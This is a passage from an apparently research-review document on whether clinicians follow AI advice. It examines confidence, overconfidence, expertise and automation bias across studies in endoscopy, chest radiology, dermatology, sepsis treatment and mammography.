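*Beyond Confidence Scores* describes the AI's accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. In the earlier paper, participants who saw this accuracy figure followed confident mistakes somewhat less than those who saw a confidence score, but the difference was not significant. Both groups followed these mistakes more than participants who saw neither figure. A clinical version would therefore need past cases that resemble the current patient in the ways that affect the AI's errors.

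Participants also rated how much they trusted the AI to give useful suggestions. Behzad and colleagues found no significant differences in trust between the groups, although the groups had followed the AI to different degrees.

### Why intention is weaker evidence

Many surveys measure how much health workers trust AI and whether they intend to use it, but don't observe their decisions. The questionnaires are often based on the Technology Acceptance Model or the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology. These models predict intention to use a technology from beliefs about it, such as whether it is useful and easy to use, whether colleagues would approve of it, and whether the workplace supports it.

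Intending to use an AI system differs from intending to follow its advice. One doctor may willingly open the tool for every patient but overrule it whenever it disagrees, while another who doesn't want to use it may follow its advice once the hospital builds it into the patient record. Doctors answering a survey also have to imagine a future situation, when they have no patient waiting and don't yet know what the AI will recommend.

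The questions can also overlap. The Wuhan trust questionnaire, for example, included a question about intention, so a correlation between trust and intention is partly a correlation between two versions of the same question. Even when the questions are distinct, people who tend to give favourable answers will do so throughout, which raises the correlation. A meta-analysis that pooled many such surveys would estimate the correlation more precisely, but it would still be a correlation with intention rather than behaviour.

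The experiment by Panigutti and colleagues shows that trust in an AI and use of its advice can diverge. Participants who rated the explanation highly also reported more trust in the AI (a correlation of 0.77) and a stronger intention to use it (0.67). But intention did not correlate significantly with weight of advice. With 28 participants, a correlation had to exceed about 0.37 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest link, though probably not one as strong as those among the questionnaire answers.

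## Do confident and overconfident clinicians ignore AI advice?

People who are surer of an answer are less likely to change it when an AI disagrees. That is sensible if they are also right more often, so confidence alone can't show whether someone is wrong to ignore the advice. The clearest link between overconfidence and rejecting good advice comes from studies of laypeople, and part of that link results from how the researchers measured it. Endoscopists and radiologists also gave AI too little weight in experiments, but the evidence that overconfidence was the reason is weak.

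### How researchers measure overconfidence

One measure of overconfidence is the score a person believes they got minus their actual score. A student who expects eight right answers out of ten and gets six has overestimated by two. The Wuhan regressions used a version of this, relating believed score to following advice while holding the actual practice score constant.

The other measure compares stated confidence with accuracy over many cases. For example, a radiologist who is 90% sure on average but right only 75% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Confidence must be stated as a probability, because a rating of seven on a scale from zero to nine doesn't show how often a doctor expects to be right.

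Some studies measure only the size of the gap, called calibration, and ignore its direction. By this measure, an underconfident person who is 75% sure and right 90% of the time is as badly calibrated as the overconfident radiologist.

Researchers also need to ask clinicians how confident they are before showing them the AI's advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement tracked an AI's expressed confidence, even after the AI was no longer involved. If a doctor reports high confidence after reading the advice, some of that confidence may have come from the AI.

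### Weighing trust against self-confidence

The idea that people compare the machine with themselves comes from research on industrial automation. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016) summarises a 1994 finding by John Lee and Neville Moray that people often choose not to use automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeds their trust in the machine.

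The finding came from experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, described in Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers, and they repeatedly rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in manual control. A model that combined the two ratings with each operator's individual bias explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. These figures aren't comparable with the much smaller share that trust explained among the dermatologists, because the model used data from the same people over time and allowed for their standing preferences.

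In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) report that operators switched to manual control when faults disabled the automatic controls, but very few switched to automatic control when disturbances undermined manual control. Operators stayed with manual control even when it led to catastrophic failure.

Relying on whichever seems more accurate, their own judgment or the AI's, is a good rule for doctors who judge both accuracies correctly. Suppose a diagnosis has two possible answers, and the doctor and the AI make unrelated mistakes. If the doctor is 90% sure and right that often, while the AI is right 80% of the time, the doctor will be right in about 69% of their disagreements and should usually keep the first answer. A doctor who feels 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time will be right in about 37% of disagreements,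 so the same rule would lead this doctor to ignore the AI when they should usually follow it.

Recent experiments outside medicine support both halves of the rule. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who were more confident in their own planning submitted answers less like the AI's advice, while those more confident in the AI submitted answers more like it. Neither effect depended significantly on the other. Resemblance is a loose measure of following advice, though, because a confident person may have started with a different plan.

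*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) comes closer to separating confidence from skill. Participants, who were not clinicians, rated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer. Higher confidence went with lower odds of adopting that answer (odds ratio 0.58), even when the analysis controlled for whether the participant's first answer and the AI's were correct. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data.

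### People who overestimate their own score

*Knowing About Knowing*, an earlier non-clinical experiment, tested overestimation directly. In it, 249 laypeople answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI's answer to each and could then change their own. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help, and 101 overestimated.

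| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Disagreement switch rate | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Relative AI reliance | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Relative self-reliance | 67% | 41% | 27% |

Participants who overestimated their scores accepted the AI's corrections of their mistakes about half as often as those who judged their scores correctly. Their trust in the AI, measured by questionnaire, did not differ significantly from the other participants', which suggests that self-assessment mattered more than trust in the AI.

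However, the actual score in this measure already includes the effect of the advice. Two participants might each start with three right answers and expect to finish with four. The AI correctly contradicts each of them once. The first accepts the correction, finishes with four and counts as accurate. The second refuses it, finishes with three and counts as overestimating. Both were equally confident, and the second looks overconfident only because they refused the advice. The researchers could have avoided this by asking participants how many of their *first* answers were right.

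Judging by their relative self-reliance, participants who overestimated themselves also didn't stubbornly defend their answers. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer only 27% of the time. Each person received only two wrong pieces of advice, so that figure rests on very few cases, but it may be a sign that this group was bad at the task in general.

A randomly chosen half of the participants then took a short tutorial that showed them their mistakes on four further questions and explained the correct answers. Among those who had misjudged their score, the average error in estimating it fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. Relative AI reliance rose from 24% to 36% among those who had overestimated their score, but this increase missed the study's strict threshold for significance. Among those who had underestimated their score, accuracy fell from 73% to 55%.

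The researchers suspect that the tutorial made the second group overconfident, or put them off the AI by exposing its mistakes. Chance may explain much of both changes, because people selected for an unusually good or bad result on six questions tend to land nearer the average on the next six, even without a tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on how often people switched.

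### Endoscopists and Barrett's oesophagus

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower gullet that can develop into cancer, and early tumours in it are hard to see. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos of the condition. They watched half the videos first without AI and then with it, and the other half in the reverse order. The AI marked suspicious areas with a heat map. After each judgement, the endoscopists rated their confidence from zero to nine.

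The researchers classified 1,034 decisions by whether the endoscopist was right without the AI, whether the AI was right, and whether the endoscopist was right with the AI.

| Endoscopist without AI | AI | Decisions | Endoscopist right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 629 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 |

Endoscopists were right in 69% of these decisions without the AI and 74% with it, while the AI alone was right in 85%. In 165 decisions, or nearly 16%, the endoscopist gave a wrong diagnosis although the AI was right. Always following the AI would have raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points, because endoscopists would have corrected those 165 decisions but got wrong the 55 in which they were right and the AI was wrong. Roser and colleagues suggest that "blind trust" in the AI would have made about 16% more decisions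 correct, but that figure leaves out the 55.

In 154 of the 165 decisions, the endoscopist had made the same mistake without the AI. These are clear cases of under-reliance. The 16% figure understates under-reliance, since endoscopists kept their mistake in 64% of the cases where the AI could have corrected it. Roser and colleagues attribute the 165 decisions to algorithm aversion, but under-reliance can have other causes.

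An endoscopist who misses a tumour on the first viewing may look at the spot the AI has marked, still see nothing wrong and conclude that the AI has raised a false alarm. This repeats an ordinary diagnostic error. Some cases were also hard to judge, and most of the endoscopists got the same ten of the 96 videos wrong. When the AI marked a tumour, its heat map sometimes stayed on the spot and sometimes flickered, and 82% of the successful corrections followed steady markings. A doctor who ignores a flickering marking is reacting to the marking itself, and might react the same way to a hesitant colleague.

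How often endoscopists changed their diagnoses fits this account at least as well as it fits algorithm aversion. They changed their diagnosis in 36% of cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and in 29% of cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. They were generally reluctant to change their minds and could barely tell good advice from bad. In a survey afterwards, they rated the AI's predictions as fairly trustworthy, and when the researchers asked why they had disregarded it, they often said only that it "did not feel right". The study didn't test whether they would have accepted the same markings more often from a human expert.

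In the other 11 of the 165 decisions, the endoscopist had been right without the AI, the AI agreed, and the endoscopist then gave the wrong diagnosis. Roser and colleagues found that experts were more likely than non-experts to change in this direction (p = 0.042) and interpret this as experts preferring their own expertise. But overconfident endoscopists would be expected to keep their original diagnosis, and these endoscopists abandoned theirs even though the AI agreed with it. The result also rests on only five changes by experts and six by non-experts, and people who judge the same video twice can be expected to make a few such reversals.

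Experts were more confident than non-experts both with and without the AI, and whether or not the AI was right. They were right in 71% of decisions without the AI and 74% with it, compared with 68% and 75% for non-experts, so their accuracy gives little reason for the extra confidence. This looks like overconfidence, but the study can't establish it because both groups rated their confidence from zero to nine and didn't estimate how often they would be right.

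It is also unclear whether confidence made the experts ignore the AI. When the AI was right, experts corrected 28% of their mistakes and non-experts corrected 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group sizes are also in doubt. The paper reports four experts but attributes 282 of the 1,034 decisions to them, which is how many six endoscopists would have made if everyone had contributed equally.

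A better test would use the confidence ratings from the round without AI. If confidence made endoscopists ignore the AI, they should have been surer of the 154 mistakes they kept than of the 86 they corrected. Ratings from the round with AI are less useful because confidence rose by about 0.8 points when endoscopists changed from wrong to right and by about 1.0 when they changed from right to wrong, although the second rise was not statistically significant.

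### How radiologists combined their own judgement with an AI's

The most detailed evidence on clinicians comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The radiologists estimated the probability that each condition was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared these answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

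The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average distance between the radiologists' assessments and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. They didn't seem to think badly of the AI, as only 16% of those surveyed afterwards considered it inaccurate.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. Such a reasoner multiplies their own odds (three to one for a probability of 75%) by the strength of the AI's evidence, which is how much more common that AI prediction is among patients with the condition than among patients without it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and the researchers gave each part a weight:

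log odds with AI = *b* × log strength of AI's evidence + *d* × log odds without AI

An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1. The researchers estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who read the same X-rays both with and without the AI. In the best-fitting version of the model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave their own judgement nearly full weight and the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight an ideal reasoner would give it. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found it in an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations.

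The table applies these weights to an AI prediction that is four times as common among patients with the condition as among patients without it. It assumes for now that the AI's evidence is entirely new to the radiologist.

| Radiologist's probability without AI | Ideal reasoner with AI | Radiologist with the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 10% |
| 30% | 63% | 40% |
| 50% | 80% | 59% |

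Advice that moves an ideal reasoner from an undecided 50% to 80% would move one who starts at a confident 5% to only about 17%. A confident clinician should therefore change their estimate less in response to the same advice, and will less often change a decision. Less switching among confident people is evidence of neglect of the advice only if the difference is larger than ideal reasoning would produce.

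These radiologists became less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Underweighting the AI can't be their only mistake, because someone who adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, is no less accurate than before.

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose that 20% of patients have a certain condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 60%. The AI predicts 40%. If it usually predicts 70% for X-rays with such a shadow, then 40% is a reassuring result, and the radiologist should lower their estimate below 60%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap would raise it, because 40% is twice the usual rate. In the experiment, radiologists raised their probabilities on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, where an ideal reasoner would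 have lowered them.

In about 23% of assessments, accounting for the overlap reversed the direction of the AI's evidence. In these cases, seeing the AI's advice moved radiologists about four points further from the experts' opinion. In another 25%, where ignoring the overlap could do no harm, the advice brought them nearly ten points closer. In the remaining half, it moved them about three points further away. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

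Radiologists underweighted the AI in every version of the model, though the exact weights varied. When the researchers assumed that radiologists allow for the overlap, including what the X-ray shows about other conditions, *b* was 0.53, but that version fitted the data worse.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that confident doctors ignore AI. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent. A radiologist who ignored the AI could not have been harmed by it, so at least some of the confident ones must have followed its advice when they shouldn't have. But part of that harm may be an artefact, because a radiologist who gives an unusually low probability on one reading will tend to give a higher one on another, with or without an AI.

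### Did overconfident radiologists gain less?

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used Agarwal and colleagues' data to sort radiologists by overconfidence, which Agarwal and colleagues had not done. Martin measured confidence as the probability a radiologist gave to the answer they thought more likely, so a radiologist who puts a condition at 10% is 90% confident that it is absent. Martin measured both confidence and accuracy from readings made without AI.

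Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 0.5 percentage points more accuracy from the AI (p = 0.026). This difference is small compared with an error rate of about 10%, but about as large as the average gain from the AI, which was 0.5 points.

The calibration measure counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence. When Martin instead used the signed gap, which distinguishes the two, more overconfident radiologists gained less from AI, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The analysis also measures how much radiologists gained, not how often they followed the AI. An overconfident radiologist could gain little because they rejected good advice or because they accepted bad advice.

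### When is it right to ignore the AI?

To judge whether a clinician is right to rely on their own judgment, researchers need to know how often the clinician is right when they feel sure but the AI disagrees. Accuracy across all cases is a poor substitute, because disagreement is a sign that either the clinician or the AI has made a mistake.

In an invented example, a clinician disagrees with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions.

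| Confidence in the first answer | Disagreements | Clinician right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Low | 70 | 14 | 56 |

The AI is right in 65 of the 100 disagreements, so always switching to its answer would beat never switching. The clinician does better still by switching only when unsure, which gives 77 right answers. Ignoring the AI in the 30 confident cases is justified because the clinician is right in 21 of them. If a second clinician felt just as sure in those 30 cases but was right in only nine, switching only when unsure would give 65 right answers, while always following the AI would give 77.

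The radiologists' data are public and include each radiologist's probability without the AI, the AI's prediction and the experts' opinion, so researchers could check whether confident radiologists were right more often than the AI when the two disagreed, and whether those who were not more accurate still kept their answers. Even if a clinician clearly had no good reason to rely on their own judgment, that would not show whether they were averse to algorithms, since an overconfident clinician should resist a colleague's advice just as much.

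## Do experts follow AI advice less than novices?

Experts usually change fewer answers than novices after seeing AI advice, partly because they have fewer mistakes to correct. Whether they are also less willing to give way when the AI contradicts them depends on what makes them experts. Researchers use the word for four different things:

- years of practice
- measured skill, meaning how well a person does the task without AI
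- specialty, the field in which a person has trained
- the person's own sense of being expert

A GP with thirty years of practice may feel expert at judging moles, yet have no training in dermatology and score no better on a test than a junior dermatologist. This GP is an expert by years of practice and self-rating, but not by specialty training or test performance.

Studies also differ in whether they measure how often people follow the advice or only how much it improves their accuracy.

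### Years of practice

The best-known evidence that experts follow AI less comes from Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. They asked 302 people in 41 countries, mostly dermatologists and dermatology trainees, to choose among seven diagnoses for images of pigmented skin lesions. Participants diagnosed each image alone, then again with help. When they saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

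In Tschandl and colleagues' study, the least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their first diagnoses, and experts changed 14.7%. Nearly all changes were to the AI's top diagnosis, so these figures are close to switch rates, which can make people seem reluctant to follow advice when they already agreed with it. The cases where experts disagreed with the AI are more informative. In those cases, experts changed their diagnosis 54% of the time when unsure and 30% when confident. Tschandl and colleagues don't give matching figures for novices, but they report that the least experienced participants tended to accept contradictory advice even when confident.

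That suggests a real difference in willingness to follow AI advice. However, only 15 participants had more than ten years of experience, and the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered.

The experts had good reason to stick with their own judgments, because they were usually right when confident. In those cases, the AI made no measurable difference to their accuracy. When they were unsure, it improved their accuracy by about 13 percentage points. Across all participants, the correlation between experience and gain in accuracy was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in gains.

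Newer work supports the result on following AI advice more than the result on gaining from it. Küper and colleagues (2025) found that German dermatologists with more years of practice relied on the AI less. But in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) found no link between years of practice and gain among 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray research by Agarwal and colleagues. They measured gain as how much closer the radiologists' probability estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100, came to the reference answer with the AI's help.

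Years of practice didn't predict which radiologists would gain more from AI help. Those with up to six years of experience gained about as much as those with more. Yu and colleagues also tried to predict gain from years of practice, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools together. The half predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the other half by 0.09. When the researchers instead split the radiologists by actual gain, the better half improved by 0.47 points and the other half got worse by 0.36.

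The two studies may be compatible. Tschandl and colleagues included people in their first year, while half of the radiologists in Yu and colleagues' study had more than six years of experience, and experience may matter most in the first few years. Yu and colleagues also measured only the gain in accuracy, not how closely radiologists followed the AI. The average gain was below 0.1 points, so a radiologist who followed the AI closely could have ended up as accurate as one who ignored it.

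#### Wrong advice and experienced readers

Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. Tschandl and colleagues gave some participants a faulty AI that favoured a random wrong diagnosis whenever the real AI would have been right. Accuracy fell in every experience group.

Dratsch and colleagues found a larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard measure of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

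| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did best, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. They might have made some of these errors without AI. The figures compare mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms unaided. Confidence may explain part of the difference between the groups. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, the inexperienced radiologists were less confident in their own ratings than the others.

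A newer study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessel walls. The table covers scans in which the AI wrongly flagged something harmless as an aneurysm.

| Readers | Rated normal without AI | Rated normal with the AI's false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 readings | 7 of 30 |
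| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The three groups did almost equally well without AI, so differences in how often they already agreed with it can't explain these results. The inexperienced readers were easier to sway, as in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, but unlike in that study, the very experienced readers were not misled at all. With so few readers, one or two unusually suggestible or stubborn people could have produced much of the pattern.

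#### Treatment advice for sepsis

Seniority did not predict behaviour in a study of treatment advice. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four past patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For three of the patients, an AI recommended how much fluid to give and how much of a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers found four patterns:

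- Seven clinicians ignored the AI in every decision.
- Twelve negotiated with it, for example by accepting its advice on fluid but not on the drug, or by putting off part of the treatment.
- Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole.
- Two accepted at least part of every recommendation.

Both clinicians in the last group were attending physicians, the most senior grade, and one had more than ten years in intensive care. The least experienced participant, with under a year, ignored the AI throughout. Attending physicians made up a similar proportion of those who ignored it (five of seven) and of all participants (15 of 24).

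A sample of 24 could easily miss a modest link with seniority. But treating sepsis may also differ from reading images, because doctors often disagree about the best treatment and may never learn whether another would have worked better. Experience would then help them less to recognise bad advice.

The negotiators also show why counting followed recommendations can mislead. Clinicians' treatment choices fully matched the AI's in about 42% of decisions when they had seen its advice, compared with 33% when they had not. Those figures leave out the many decisions in which clinicians took only part of the advice.

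### Measured skill

Less skilled people should gain most from a good AI, because they have more mistakes to correct. Yu and colleagues tested this using the radiologists' error rates without AI as a measure of skill. They found that a common way of analysing such data can make less skilled radiologists appear to gain more even when they don't.

A radiologist who misreads an X-ray once will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI. If researchers use the first reading to measure both the radiologist's skill and the improvement with AI, the error makes the radiologist look weak and the AI look helpful. When Yu and colleagues calculated both from the same X-rays, each extra point of error without AI was associated with about 0.3 points more improvement with it. When they measured skill on one set of X-rays and improvement on another, the association was no longer statistically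 significant. Older studies that sorted clinicians by score and measured improvement on the same cases may have the same flaw.

The AI's errors mattered much more. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the reference answer, but rose by nearly 17 points in the rare cases when the estimate was off by more than 80.

A later study of skin lesions, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), did find larger gains among less skilled clinicians. An AI raised the accuracy of 41 clinicians from 69% to 80%. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points for clinicians with low competency, 12 for those with medium competency and 6 for those with high competency. The AI alone was 81% accurate, so clinicians who started furthest below it had the most to gain. In the chest X-ray data, the AI barely helped the average radiologist,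 so there was little gain that skill could predict.

Neither study shows whether skilled people are less willing to take advice. In the Wuhan prescribing experiment, better students switched to the AI's drug less often, but mostly because they had already chosen it.

### Specialty and medical training

Specialists gain less from AI than other doctors do in skin cancer diagnosis, where most of this evidence comes from. A meta-analysis of 12 studies, *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024), found the smallest improvement among dermatologists and the largest among non-dermatologists. A newer review, *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026), reports that AI raised the share of cancers that generalists detected from 64.6% to 92.5%. Among expert dermatologists, the share rose from 84.2% to 86.3%.

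Generalists improved more with AI only partly because they had more missed cancers to catch. They caught about 79% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed, while dermatologists caught about 13%. The cancers that dermatologists miss may also be harder for an AI to detect. But generalists also became about six points worse at recognising harmless lesions, while dermatologists did not. We would expect this if generalists accepted more of the AI's suggestions, including false alarms.

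The pattern is weaker in chest radiology. In Yu and colleagues' data, specialists in chest imaging gained no more or less from AI than other radiologists. In Gaube and colleagues' first experiment, radiologists rated AI advice lower but did not clearly follow it less.

#### Laypeople, students and physicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how people with and without medical training respond to AI explanations. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either written by a language model or of another kind.

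With the written explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points on images where the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points where it was wrong. With the prediction alone, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. Columbia University's own account, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), gives the first two figures as percentages ("about 13%" and "about 21%") instead of percentage points. Ten images with a gain of 13.4 points and two with a loss of 21.1 average out to a gain of 7.7 points, which is the overall improvement Xu and colleagues report.

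Laypeople were right about 70% of the time without AI, so they had more right answers to lose than mistakes to correct. The larger fall therefore does not mean that they followed wrong advice more readily than right advice. If the 70% rate was the same for both kinds of image, right advice corrected a net of about 44% of their mistakes, and wrong advice made them lose about 30% of their right answers.

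In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease in an image, with hundreds of possible answers. The AI raised the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians from the AI's errors.

However, the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, and replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't lower accuracy. The AI was right about four times in five, but with its help the physicians put the correct disease first in only a third of cases, and among their top three in about 60%. Some of their steadiness may therefore come from giving the AI's advice little weight, whether it was right or wrong.

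Xu and colleagues acknowledged that the two experiments are not directly comparable, so they gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This is better evidence that training matters, because both groups did the same task.

The researchers also called participants "deferential" if they never got an image right when the AI got it wrong. More students than physicians met this definition, and deferential participants had been less accurate without AI. But the definition doesn't separate deference from low skill. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 78% chance of misreading two images that the AI got wrong, and so of being labeled deferential.

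Seeing the AI's answer first may weaken any protection that training gives against deferring to it. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis. With roughly 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of three or four people.

### The person's own sense of being expert

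Feeling like an expert may make people resist advice even when they are no more skilled than others. The most direct evidence is a preregistered online experiment by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, which followed a smaller pilot. Its 455 participants were members of the public making personal finance decisions. The "experts" were the 115 who rated their own financial skill highest, so the experiment measured perceived rather than professional expertise.

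Participants made eight decisions, choosing once before seeing the AI's advice and again after. For some participants, the AI advised on every decision. For others, it declined to advise on two randomly selected decisions in the middle of the session, and the instructions described this as a deliberate policy of advising selectively. In the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone and always recommended something other than the participant's first choice, so the acceptance rates for those decisions measure how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation when it disagreed with them.

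| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined to advise |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI always gave advice, people who considered themselves experts accepted its recommendations about half as often as everyone else. Their odds of accepting were still about two-thirds lower even after accounting for how confident they were in a particular answer and whether they had chosen well at first.

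An AI that sometimes withheld advice narrowed this gap. Its effect differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.016), although the small fall among the other participants was not significant by itself. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded when the AI gave no advice, which suggests that their response depended on how skilled they believed they were.

Having the AI sometimes withhold advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance. Among self-rated experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session if the AI always advised, but went from 61% to 67% if it sometimes withheld advice. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constantly weighing advice tires people who trust their own judgement. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but this accounted for only about two points of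 the 15-point difference in their acceptance.

This experiment used only sound advice, so it can't show whether people who feel expert are also better at rejecting bad advice. Nobody has repeated it with clinicians.

Some clinicians seem to have a similar attitude. In the sepsis study, some participants, particularly experienced ones, treated their own practice as the standard and assumed the AI had learned from less skilled colleagues. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025), an interview study on melanoma detection, many experts thought AI would improve accuracy only for less experienced clinicians, and saw it as a way to check their own decisions. The expert endoscopists in the Barrett's oesophagus study were also more confident than their colleagues but hardly more accurate.

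Confidence in one's own skill does not necessarily affect every use of AI. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 61 dermatologists rated their own expertise with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Their ratings did not predict how much more accurate they were when the AI explained its diagnoses than when it did not (a correlation of −0.08). Because they received AI advice in both cases, those who rated themselves as more expert may still have been less willing to accept it, with or without explanations.

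### Which kind of expertise predicts what?

| Kind of expertise | Following AI advice | Gaining accuracy from it |
|---|---|---|
| Years of practice | Somewhat less following in image reading, but no clear link in sepsis treatment | A weak link at most |
| Measured skill | Fewer changed answers, mainly because there are fewer disagreements | Less gain when the AI is better than most of its users |
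| Specialty | Probably less following in skin cancer diagnosis | Less gain in skin cancer diagnosis, but no difference in chest radiology |
| Own sense of being expert | Much less acceptance when the AI disagrees, but only shown in laypeople | Little evidence from clinicians |

Seeing oneself as an expert has the clearest link with refusing advice, but the evidence for this is the furthest from medicine. The clinical studies mostly group people by years of experience or specialty, which tend to go together with both skill and self-belief. When an experienced dermatologist overrules an AI, we can't tell from their years in practice whether they are recognising its mistake or overrating their own judgement.

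To separate these explanations, researchers could test clinicians' skill on one set of cases and ask how expert they feel before showing them any advice. On a second set, they could compare how often equally skilled clinicians accept advice they initially disagreed with, analysing right and wrong advice separately. If those who feel more expert reject more of the right advice but no more of the wrong advice, their self-belief is making them less accurate.

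## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

Wrong AI advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice. In an experiment with 457 US clinicians, it lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. But the harm varies with the kind of error and the form of the advice. Intensive care doctors who received poor treatment plans often chose better ones.

### Why researchers plant errors

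Suppose an AI advises on 100 patients and is wrong about ten. One doctor follows all of its advice, and another follows only the 90 correct recommendations. The first doctor follows the AI more often but treats ten more patients wrongly. If the AI had been right about every patient, both doctors would have followed all of its advice, and the difference between them would not have shown.

The first doctor shows automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera and colleagues write that automation bias may benefit patients where a model performs well and harm them where it is inaccurate.

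Researchers can study the mistakes an AI makes on its own, as Khanna and colleagues did with GPT-4o. But a more accurate system may make too few mistakes to study, and those mistakes are probably on difficult cases that clinicians would also get wrong without help. Researchers can instead plant errors, which lets them pair the same case with both right and wrong advice, but they still need to know how clinicians perform without advice.

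Clinicians who follow wrong AI advice aren't necessarily showing algorithm appreciation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) notes that in the first X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

### Biased predictions about respiratory failure

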